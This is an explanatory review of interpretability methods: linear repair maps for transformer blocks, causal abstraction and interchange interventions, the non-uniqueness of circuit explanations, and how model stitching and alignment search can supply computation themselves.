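On held-out text, the best linear map explains over 99% of the variance for some blocks of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a Llama model of similar size, and under 30% for others. The values jump up and down with depth, even between neighbouring blocks. Each model's pattern is similar across Wikipedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95.

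These patterns seem to be mostly learned. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same width and activation function, but different blocks are nearly linear in each. This comparison is inconclusive because the models differ in other ways. Balogh attributes much of the gap between the families to how they encode position and whether attention and feed-forward blocks run in sequence or in parallel. Variation within one model is better evidence. The blocks in Pythia-2.8B all have the same design but differ in their trained weights and the inputs they receive, and the damage from replacing one ranges from 1.9% to 513%.

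In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found an almost perfect linear relationship between the streams at successive layers, with a score of 0.99 out of 1. The score fell when they left out the part of the stream that each layer passes through unchanged, since layers usually add little to it. In every model they examined, the stream became less linear during pretraining and more linear again during fine-tuning. A good linear fit is therefore not evidence that a block learned anything in training, although training does seem to determine which blocks end up far from linear. A more direct control would fit the same maps to the same blocks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of comparison for interpretability methods in general.

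### When a close fit still does damage

Perplexity can rise sharply even when R² is high. In the first block of the small Llama, the best linear map explains 96% of the variance, but inserting it adds 76 points to a perplexity of about 41. In GPT-2 small's first block, the best linear map explains only 79%, but inserting it adds 2.6 points.

This is partly because R² gives the most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a block's output has two entries, one with a variance of 10,000 and the other with a variance of 1. A map that predicts the first perfectly and explains none of the variance in the second has an R² of 0.9999. If the later layers mainly read the second entry, the repaired model has lost most of the information they use. One block of GPT-2 small comes close to this. Its overall R² is 0.996, but the median R² for individual entries is only 0.16, because a single direction accounts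 for nearly all the variance.

Perplexity also depends on the layers after the block. R² compares the map's output with the original output at one point in the network, and later layers may shrink or amplify an error there. An error in the first block passes through every later layer, and some models tolerate such errors much better than others. The fit and the perplexity therefore have to be measured separately.

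### Carried forward or newly computed?

If a linear map can predict part of a later activation from an earlier one, the model may simply have carried that part forward. Szablewski and Masiak (2025) used this idea in *Activation Transport Operators* to study Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They fitted ridge regressions from the residual stream at one layer to the stream k layers later at the same token. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384. For each feature, they compared how far the true and predicted vectors extended in its direction. They took a high R² as a sign that the model had transported the feature and a low R² as a sign that later layers had synthesised it.

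Between nearby layers, the maps predicted many features with an R² above 0.95. Scores fell as the gap between layers grew, and they were generally lower in later layers. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features while keeping old ones, but later layers have to replace existing features with new ones. They don't explain one result that doesn't fit this account. For layer 21, the average score was lowest when the map started ten layers earlier, and it rose again when the map started even earlier.

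They also wanted to know how close each map came to the best possible linear prediction. To find the limit, they rescale the vectors at both layers so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. They then pair directions in the earlier layer with directions in the later one, choosing the pairs with the highest correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. A map of rank r, which can carry at most r independent directions, can explain no more than

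ceiling(r) = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρᵣ²) / d

of the variance. Transport efficiency is the share that the fitted map explains, measured on the rescaled vectors, divided by this ceiling. With d = 2 and correlations of 1 and 0.5, for example, the ceiling at rank 2 is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. A map that explains 0.5 of the variance has an efficiency of 0.8. An efficiency of 1 would mean that no linear map could do better, even if most of the variance remained unexplained.

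For neighbouring layers, efficiency kept rising with rank and approached the ceiling near full rank. Over seven or ten layers, it levelled off at a lower rank and a lower efficiency. From the same correlations, Szablewski and Masiak estimate that linear transport uses 2,198 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions between neighbouring layers and 1,291 over ten. These estimates are a poor guide to how much the model transports, because the formula, (Σρ²)² / Σ(ρ²)², measures how evenly the correlations are spread, regardless of their size. If every ρ² were 0.1, it would give all 2,304 dimensions, although a linear map could explain only a tenth of the variance.

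In a further check, the map's prediction replaced the stream at five of 256 positions. When the map spanned fewer than five layers, this did less than 1.2% of the damage caused by zeroing the same positions, and when it spanned ten, 7.1%. Those figures correspond to recovery fractions of more than 0.98 and about 0.93. But zeroing the whole stream is so disruptive that any reasonable repair looks good by comparison.

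Either label, "transported" or "synthesised", can be wrong. If a later layer builds a new feature by adding two old ones, a linear map predicts it perfectly and the method counts it as transported, as Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge. A feature may also be predictable only because it tends to occur alongside something upstream. A feature that attention copied unchanged from another token can look synthesised, because the maps only connect a token to itself. All the results also come from one model.

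### Averages and rare inputs

Szablewski and Masiak also left most features out of their feature scores. They selected about 5% of the dictionary, favouring features with a clear meaning and a strong effect on the output, then dropped any that fired fewer than ten times in the test data or had an R² of −1 or below. These are sensible ways to avoid noisy estimates, but they remove rare features and the worst failures, so the average doesn't reflect how well the maps do on them.

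Averaging the loss over all tokens gives rare cases little weight. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a computation that the map lacks, and the loss on that token rises by 5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.005 nats and perplexity by 0.5%, which would be acceptable for compression. But on the affected token, the probability of the right continuation falls by a factor of about 148.

Balogh found a milder version of this in GPT-2 Medium. When he replaced the feed-forward block in layer 12 with its linear fit, the median increase in a token's loss was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. For one token in twenty, then, the probability the model gave the correct token fell by more than a third. He tried to identify these cases by listing 221 tokens that seemed to need the original block. Of the 149 that appeared often enough to check in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still needed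 it, and the linear fit did better than the block on 40. Whether a token needed the block depended mostly on its context, so a test set can include every common word and still miss the contexts where the linear fit fails.

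## What would it take to identify the causal structure?

Suppose a repair map had none of these failures, and the repaired model gave the same answer as the intact one on every input. Two networks that work in quite different ways could still both pass this test. To tell them apart, researchers need a precise way to state what depends on what inside a network, and an experiment whose outcome depends on those relationships. They have borrowed both from causal inference.

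### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. For example, the variables might be a, b, S and "output", with the rules S = a + b and output = S. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) count one variable as a parent of another if changing the first alone would change the second in at least one situation. They call each rule a "mechanism", a narrower use of the word than in "the mechanism of a behaviour".

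A neural network is a structural causal model whose variables are its activations and whose weights determine how those activations affect one another. In that sense, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about it. But a person can't understand how the network works from billions of multiplications. Identifying the causal structure means finding a much smaller causal model, with variables such as "the sum" or "the name that occurs twice", and showing that the network works that way.

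An intervention overrides one or more of the rules. A hard intervention replaces a rule with a constant, and the later variables still follow their usual rules. Zero ablation and activation patching are both hard interventions. A soft intervention replaces a rule with another rule. Inserting a repair map is a soft intervention, because the map still computes a value from its input.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A drug trial can show that a drug raises the recovery rate without showing whether a given patient would have recovered anyway. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) describes the standard way to evaluate a counterfactual. One first uses what happened to infer the background factors that influenced the case, then changes the variable of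 interest and works out the result with those factors unchanged.

### Two networks that add

Two networks, A and B, each have two hidden units and output the sum of a and b. Network A stores the sum in its first unit and a copy of a in its second, but its output depends only on the first. Network B stores a in its first unit and b in its second, and adds them at the output.

Zeroing the hidden layer makes both networks output 0 for every input. The repair is a linear map from the inputs to the output, and two examples are enough to fit it. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) should both give 1, so both coefficients are 1. Both repaired networks are then right on every input, and the recovery fraction is 1 by any metric.

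Suppose we now run each network on (5, 1), record its first hidden unit, and copy that value into a run on (2, 3). In network A the value is 6, and the output becomes 6. In network B the value is 5, and the output becomes 5 + 3 = 8.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | a + b | a |
| Second hidden unit | a (unused) | b |
| Output for (2, 3), intact | 5 | 5 |
| Output with the hidden layer zeroed | 0 | 0 |
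| Output after the linear repair | 5 | 5 |
| Output with the first unit copied from (5, 1) | 6 | 8 |

The recovery test can't distinguish the networks because the repair bypasses everything that differs between them. Linear probes can't distinguish them either, because subtracting A's second unit from its first gives b, so a linear map can read the same quantities from both hidden layers. Zeroing only the first unit does distinguish them, since A then outputs 0 and B outputs 3. But this shows only how much the output depends on the unit. Copying in the unit's value from another run also tests what the unit represents.

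Trained networks can differ in a similar way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small recurrent networks that had learned to track, without error, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. To find which hidden units carried the answer, the experimenters copied groups of units from one run into another. The smallest group that worked in more than 90% of tests had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

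### Causal abstraction

Copying the first unit from (5, 1) into (2, 3) is an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines this as running the model on one input, the base, while setting chosen variables to the values they would have on another input, the source. Using the intervention as a test requires a hypothesis that predicts its result. Suppose the hypothesis is the causal model S = a + b, output = S, with the first hidden unit playing the role of S. In the causal model, setting S to its value on (5, 1) gives an output of 6. Network A's output matches this prediction, but network B's does not.

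The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if such predictions are correct for every intervention on its variables. The theory predates its use on neural networks, and *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) traces it to work by Rubenstein and colleagues on when two causal models of the same system are consistent.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network first adds x and y and then adds z. To test this, they would copy the activations at the supposed site of x + y from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), and expect the output to be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the site of z, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network. Unlike a successful probe, this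 result would show that the network uses the sum.

The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (base–source pairs where the network's output matches the prediction) / (all base–source pairs)

When the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the hypothesis about the first unit has an IIA of 1 in network A. If the source input is a′ and b′, the hypothesis predicts that network B will output a′ + b′, but it outputs a′ + b. These are equal only when b = b′, so the IIA in network B is 0.1. A researcher who tested only pairs of inputs with the same second number would find perfect agreement.

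*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing by definition, which makes it hard to reason about partial explanations. IIA allows partial scores, but they are ambiguous. A score of 0.9 could mean that the network follows the algorithm on most inputs, or that the algorithm is wrong but happens to give the same output on most pairs. Such coincidental matches occur on a tenth of the pairs in network B.

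The result also depends on the site, so a claim about causal structure is incomplete without both the site and the variable. Copying both of network B's hidden units from (5, 1) gives 5 + 1 = 6, and the IIA for the pair is 1. The small model is true of B's hidden layer as a whole but not of its first unit. Network B also passes if the experimenter swaps only the part of the hidden layer that lies along the direction (1, 1), which is the kind of site that the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) learns from data.

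### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence supports. They use a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with a model that refuses some requests.

| Level | Question | Supported by a positive answer | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
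| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

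A recovery score is interventional evidence. It supports the claim that inserting a particular map at a particular site after a particular disturbance restores task performance on inputs like those tested.

Even evidence from the right level can fit several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues put hypotheses in the same equivalence class if no available test can distinguish them. Networks A and B are in the same class if we can only run the recovery test, but not if we can also copy single units between runs. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet.

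They place activation patching at the second level because, they argue, a counterfactual requires a structural model of the background factors, which patching does not supply. This placement is open to question. If a network runs without randomness, the prompt and the weights are the only background factors, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed gives exactly the output that the change would have produced. This seems to answer the counterfactual about the activation. Their argument is stronger for counterfactuals about concepts, such as "if the model had taken the Eiffel Tower to be in Rome", because it is unclear which activations should change and which should stay the same. They leave the question of when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning to future research.

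Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often claims exceed the evidence. Language models classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the level of the method and the level implied by the wording. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Typically, a paper used patching and then described "the circuit" for a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues accept that "the circuit" may mean "the circuit we found", and the figure falls to 47% if such conventional phrases are not counted. The language models also agreed only moderately on how to classify the claims. The study is therefore evidence that the field's wording can mislead, but not that half of its findings are wrong.

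### Sufficient, necessary and unique

A third network, C, adds numbers that are never negative. It stores a + b in both of its hidden units and outputs whichever unit is larger. On (2, 3), both units hold 5. Zeroing both makes the output 0, and restoring either one brings it back to 5. Either unit is therefore sufficient for complete recovery, but neither is necessary, because the output stays at 5 if the experimenter zeroes just one of them.

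Necessity also depends on what else stays fixed. If the experimenter keeps the second unit at 0 throughout, the first becomes necessary.

Interchange interventions can mislead us about network C unless we run them in both directions. Copying the first unit's value from (5, 1) into (2, 3) raises the output from 5 to 6, which is what would happen if that unit alone carried the sum. Copying its value from (2, 3) into (5, 1) leaves the output at 6, because the second unit still holds 6. If the first unit alone carried the sum, the output would fall to 5.

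Joshi and colleagues make the same argument about language models. Patching can show that changing a set of components is sufficient to shift the model's behaviour, on average over the prompts tested. Calling the set "the mechanism" also implies that the behaviour would have failed without these components and that no other set would have done as well. They endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to damage the components in a clean run, which tests necessity, as well as restoring them in a damaged run. To show that the set is unique, a researcher has to define which alternatives count and then rule them out.

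A repair map is sufficient in a weaker sense than a patch, because the map is not part of the intact model. If it restores performance, then the map and the surviving layers are together enough for the task, but this does not show what the missing layers did.

### How many explanations fit one network?

In a very small network, researchers can check the alternatives one by one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which they had trained to compute XOR. XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They searched for explanations in two ways, both of which interpretability researchers use on larger models.

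One way to identify the causal structure is to find the circuit first, by running every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and keeping those that compute XOR perfectly. A search of this kind found 85 circuits. The next step was to look for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each neuron in a circuit. On average, 536 different sets of gates fitted each circuit.

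The other approach starts with the algorithm. The researchers took two procedures for building XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for groups of neurons that matched each intermediate gate with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Both procedures fit perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues list every placement for another XOR network, in which four of 56 candidate formulas fitted, in 12 placements. Two of the formulas are

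(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

These are the same formula rewritten by De Morgan's laws, and their placements use the same neurons. They differ only in whether a given activation counts as true or false. The other two formulas are related in the same way. Merging each pair leaves two algorithms and six placements.

The circuit-first counts also include explanations that an intervention could distinguish. One neuron in the same network receives two signals, "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". The first is true whenever the second is, so the gates "first or second" and "copy the first" give the same output on every network input, and both count as valid interpretations. Forcing the first signal to be false and the second to be true would make the gates' outputs differ, which would rule one of them out.

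The six remaining placements all have an IIA of 1 but differ in which neuron carries "A or B", so even the stricter test does not identify a unique placement. Usually, fewer algorithms and placements fit than in the headline example. Across many networks in the basic version of the experiment, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted, in about ten placements.

As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

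They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that several circuits fit the same behaviour in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but all carry out the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, finds that its alternative circuits are not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

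### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously. They also note that physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different quantities but make the same predictions.

The comparison works well for explanations that agree about every possible intervention, such as the two versions of the XOR formula. It works less well for networks A and B, because they respond differently to the same intervention. Setting the first hidden unit to 10 makes network A output 10 on every input, while network B outputs 10 + b. This difference matters to someone who plans to edit a hidden unit, though not to someone who only wants sums.

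Joshi and colleagues give a more general reply to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who propose judging interpretability work by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on such a task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. Their example is probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed. They concede that extensive robustness testing partly addresses this concern.

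They also suggest that different uses need different degrees of identification. A yes-or-no classifier requires knowing the model's representation only up to an affine transformation. Steering a model towards a concept requires finding the subspace that contains it, and editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements.

For those who do want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the simplest one. In their experiments, this didn't narrow the options to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than a completely different one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and in testing it against several criteria at once. But they suspect that more than one explanation may meet even strict criteria, partly because many of the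 searches are computationally intractable.

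## Can the fitted map supply the missing computation itself?

A repair map fitted to make a model give the right answers may end up doing part of the task itself. For example, a network that stores its inputs a and b in two hidden units and always outputs the value of the first can't add. If we insert a linear map after the hidden layer and train it on examples of addition, the map will learn to write a + b into the first unit, and the network will output correct sums. The hidden layer already held b, but the original network never used it, and all the addition happens in the map.

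Here the "repaired" network scores higher than the intact one, which shows that the fitted map is supplying some of the computation itself. We lose this warning sign when the intact model can already do the task, because the repaired model may match it exactly even though the map is computing something the model used to compute in another way.

### Matching activations or matching answers

Researchers fit these maps in two main ways. Let h be the vector that enters the map, h* the vector that the intact model computes at the point where the map's output goes, and g the layers that follow. Direct matching looks for the map T that minimises the average of

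‖T(h) − h*‖

which is the distance between the map's output and the original activation. Task-loss matching minimises the average of

loss(g(T(h)), y)

where y is the right answer. The least-squares repairs in *ReplaceMe* and *SHIFT-LLM* are forms of direct matching. Task-loss matching allows the map to produce any vector at all, provided that the later layers turn it into the right answer.

Take network B from the earlier comparison, which stores a and b in its two hidden units and adds them at the output. Suppose we zero the hidden layer and fit a linear map from the inputs to the two units:

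first unit = p·a + q·b

second unit = r·a + s·b

The output is then (p + r)a + (q + s)b. This is correct for every input whenever p + r = 1 and q + s = 1, and infinitely many sets of coefficients meet both conditions. Only one of them, with p and s equal to 1 and q and r equal to 0, satisfies direct matching. Under task-loss matching, p = 10, q = −4, r = −9 and s = 5 fits equally well.

| | First unit on (2, 3) | Second unit on (2, 3) | Output | Output with the first unit copied from (5, 1) |
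|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Map with p = s = 1, q = r = 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Map with p = 10, q = −4, r = −9, s = 5 | 8 | −3 | 5 | 43 |

Both repairs have a recovery fraction of 1, but the second produces a hidden state that the intact network never has on this input. No score on the task can show this, but an interchange intervention does, and inspecting the hidden units directly would too.

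### Stitching networks together

Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from model stitching. Researchers join the first layers of one trained network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver) through an affine map, and train only the map. If the combined network scores about as well as the receiver alone, they usually conclude that the two networks represent similar information at the join. A repair map fitted after layer deletion is a stitch in which the same network is both sender and receiver.

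Doubts about that conclusion began when *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) found that layers at very different depths could often be stitched with high accuracy. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity compared task-loss and direct matching on image classifiers in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Within each network, they stitched every layer to itself and to every other layer, and checked which source layer gave the highest accuracy for each target layer. The target layer itself should be the best source, since it provides the exact activation and the map doesn't need to change it.

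With direct matching, the top-ranked layer was always the layer itself. With task-loss matching, this happened in 63.75% of cases for the convolutional networks and 24.17% for the transformers. Most of the stitched networks were very accurate, so small differences may have decided many of these rankings. For the same reason, the accuracies gave little information about which layers resembled each other.

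Balogh and Jelasity then trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. In most cases, the detector could tell the task-trained map's output from real activations almost perfectly. It could do so even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map started as the identity and was therefore already correct. Training for a slightly lower loss then moved the map away from the identity. By contrast, when maps fitted by direct matching produced an accurate stitched network, the detector classified their output as normal.

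Direct matching was not reliable, however, when stitched accuracy was used to find the corresponding layer in a separately trained network. For the convolutional networks, it succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with 35% for task-loss matching. For the transformers, direct matching succeeded in 12% of cases and task-loss matching in 10%, while guessing among the twelve layers would succeed in 8%.

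### A digit classifier that never receives a digit

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which the sender and receiver relied on different information. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so a network could classify the images by colour or shape. One ResNet-18 learned from images with random backgrounds and had to use shape. Another learned from plain patches of colour. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network and trained the map on the digits with matching backgrounds, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

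The colour network was trained only on colours, but its activations on a coloured digit might still carry some trace of the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained and tested the map on plain coloured patches, with a receiver trained on greyscale digits. That receiver alone scores 99.0% on greyscale digits. With the colour network's activations stitched in, the combination scored 100% at every layer they tried, although no image contained a digit.

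They then replaced the sender with random vectors. They drew ten, one per class, added noise to make 6,000 samples of each, and fed these through a map into the network that classified by shape. The combination was again as accurate as the receiver alone. In other experiments, they stitched a network trained on photographs into one that recognises birdsong.

A map can produce these results by sending each of the ten clusters of vectors it receives to a state that makes the receiver output the corresponding digit. The receiver's later layers still turn that state into an output, but the map determines which colour counts as which digit. More generally, *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) points out that a successful stitch only has to produce a small set of states that are sufficient for each behaviour, and can ignore the natural variation in the receiver's activations.

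According to Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, if the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of their input, a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender's activations contain all the information about the answer that the receiver's do. The colour network meets this condition because the colour determines the label. By the data-processing inequality, the map can't have created this information, but it can supply the rule that connects the information to an answer, and that rule may be the computation whose origin is in question.

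Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching in both directions, since a layer's input can often stand in for its output but not the other way round. Stitching both ways would probably not separate the colour and shape networks on coloured digits, where either cue predicts the other. A second result of theirs is more useful here. If two sets of activations carry equivalent information for a detailed task, they also do so for any coarser task derived from it, but not the reverse. Recovering the whole distribution over next tokens is therefore better evidence than recovering the choice between two options, which a map can restore by producing only two suitable states.

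### Matching the later layers as well

Direct matching has the same weakness as R²: it takes no account of how much the later layers depend on each direction. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a compromise that they call functional latent alignment. The stitched network has to reproduce the receiver's activations at the join and at each later layer up to the last hidden one. The quantity to minimise is the average over inputs of

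Σ cₗ · ‖sₗ − gₗ‖ / ‖gₗ‖

where gₗ is the receiver's own activation at layer l, sₗ is the stitched network's activation at the same layer, and the weights cₗ add up to one. Dividing by ‖gₗ‖ stops layers with large activations from dominating the sum. An error that later layers discard now affects only the first few terms, and one that they amplify affects many.

This did not solve the problem. Athanasiadis and colleagues added small patterns of coloured pixels to photographs so that the pattern revealed the class, then stitched together two networks that had never seen such patterns. They compared how often the stitched network agreed with the receiver when the patterns were correct and when they were permuted across classes. The fitted map used the patterns under every objective they tried, including direct matching and their own. This is probably because the receiver's activations differ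 between classes, so anything that predicts the class also helps predict the activations.

Their remedy changes the training images instead of the objective. For each photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same sender activation at the join as the photograph does. They then show this synthetic image to the receiver and use its response as the target for training the map. If the receiver depends on features that the sender ignores, its response to the synthetic image will have little to do with the photograph, and a map trained on such targets will fail on real images. With this change, the stitched networks largely stopped exploiting the added patterns, and a network trained to rely on coloured pixels no longer appeared similar to an ordinary one.

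The remedy helps little with layer repair within a single model. The deleted layers computed their output only from the stream that entered them, so two inputs that produce the same stream at every position before those layers also produce the same stream after them. The synthetic images would therefore reproduce the original targets.

### Searching for a variable by rotation

Researchers also fit maps when they look for causal structure, so the same worry applies to their results. A hypothesis about a network may say that it computes some intermediate variable without saying which activations hold it. The variable often lies along a direction that combines many units. Distributed alignment search looks for this direction by rotating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of the coordinates between two runs, and rotating back:

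h′ = Qᵀ[(I − D)Qh + DQh_source]

Here h is the activation on the base input, and h_source is the activation on the source input. Q is a rotation, so its inverse is its transpose Qᵀ. D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros elsewhere.

Rotating network B's hidden layer by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. For the base input (2, 3) they are 5/√2 and 1/√2, and for the source input (5, 1) the first coordinate is 6/√2. Replacing 5/√2 with 6/√2 and rotating back gives hidden values of 2.5 and 3.5, so the output is 6. We would expect this output if the first rotated coordinate holds the sum.

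In practice, the rotation has to be learned. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to assign to the variable, freezes the network's weights, and uses gradient descent to adjust Q until the outputs after swapping match the hypothesis. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs of inputs. Grant extends the method to two networks by learning a rotation for each and testing swaps within and between them.

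The training signal is the network's output, as in task-loss matching. A rotation is much more restricted than an arbitrary map, because it can't stretch anything and the swapped coordinates come from a real run. But it is still flexible, since rotating a vector with 1,000 entries involves about half a million adjustable numbers.

### Any algorithm fits any network

If a restricted map could find a variable that the network doesn't use, an unrestricted one should be able to find almost anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it can. They allow the alignment map to be any invertible function instead of a rotation, and show that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets these conditions:

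- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers almost never map two prompts to the same final vector, which makes the second condition plausible. The third condition can fail in principle in language models with very large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues argue that it seems to hold in practice.

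The theorem works because a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, so each activation identifies its input, and the map can assign the variables the values the algorithm would give them for that input. After a swap, the map can return an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. Constructing such a map requires complete information about the network, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that the map exists, but not whether anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

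They therefore ran experiments with reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. In the first, a small network compares two pairs of items and reports whether the two comparisons have the same result. With rotations, two hypothesised algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. This could be taken as evidence of where the network computes the intermediate comparisons. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

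The second set of experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the John-and-Mary task, with the order of the names as the hypothesised variable. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the map must be supplying most of the computation. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA before, at and after that point.

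Rotations gave more believable results. Their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that a rotation may also learn some of the task.

### What the limit to linear maps assumes

A linear map can't act as a general lookup table, so its success is some evidence about how the network arranges its activations. Restricting the map to be linear is justified if networks store the relevant variables along directions or in linear subspaces, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear search can miss it, and the low score will look like evidence that the network doesn't use the variable.

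Whether this matters for language models is unsettled. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a plainly non-linear way, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, so the lack of examples is not very strong evidence against non-linear storage. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify this formally. They advise choosing linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

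The restriction also doesn't rule out false positives. The maps that Smith and colleagues used to turn colours into digits were essentially linear, and later layers did the remaining computation. In *Parasite Features* (2026), linear alignment maps combined causally unrelated features to imitate a hypothesised variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater for maps that could stretch the activations as well as rotate them, but on harder tasks, rotations alone failed to find meaningful variables.

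### When a close match does not help

Direct matching avoids much of the trouble with task-trained maps, but its output may be useless to the layers that receive it. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M. Both models read the same prompts and split them into the same tokens. After they rescaled all vectors to length 1, the map's predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's activations and an R² of about 0.88.

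They then inserted the translated activations into the larger model while it answered 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning. The table gives the share of answers that contained the correct word or phrase.

| What happened to the larger model's activations | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.84% |
| Replaced with the model's own activations | 8.84% |
| Small translated vector added | 9.26% |
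| Partly replaced with translated vectors | 4.88% |
| Fully replaced, after correcting the length | 0.76% |
| Fully replaced, without correction | 0.25% |
| Replaced with vectors translated from other questions | 0.59% |
| Replaced with random vectors of normal length | 0.00% |

The second row shows that inserting activations did no harm. The slight gain in the third row could be due to chance. Full replacement destroyed nearly all the performance. The uncorrected vectors were about 80 times too short, but this explains little of the loss, because correcting their length recovered only half a percentage point.

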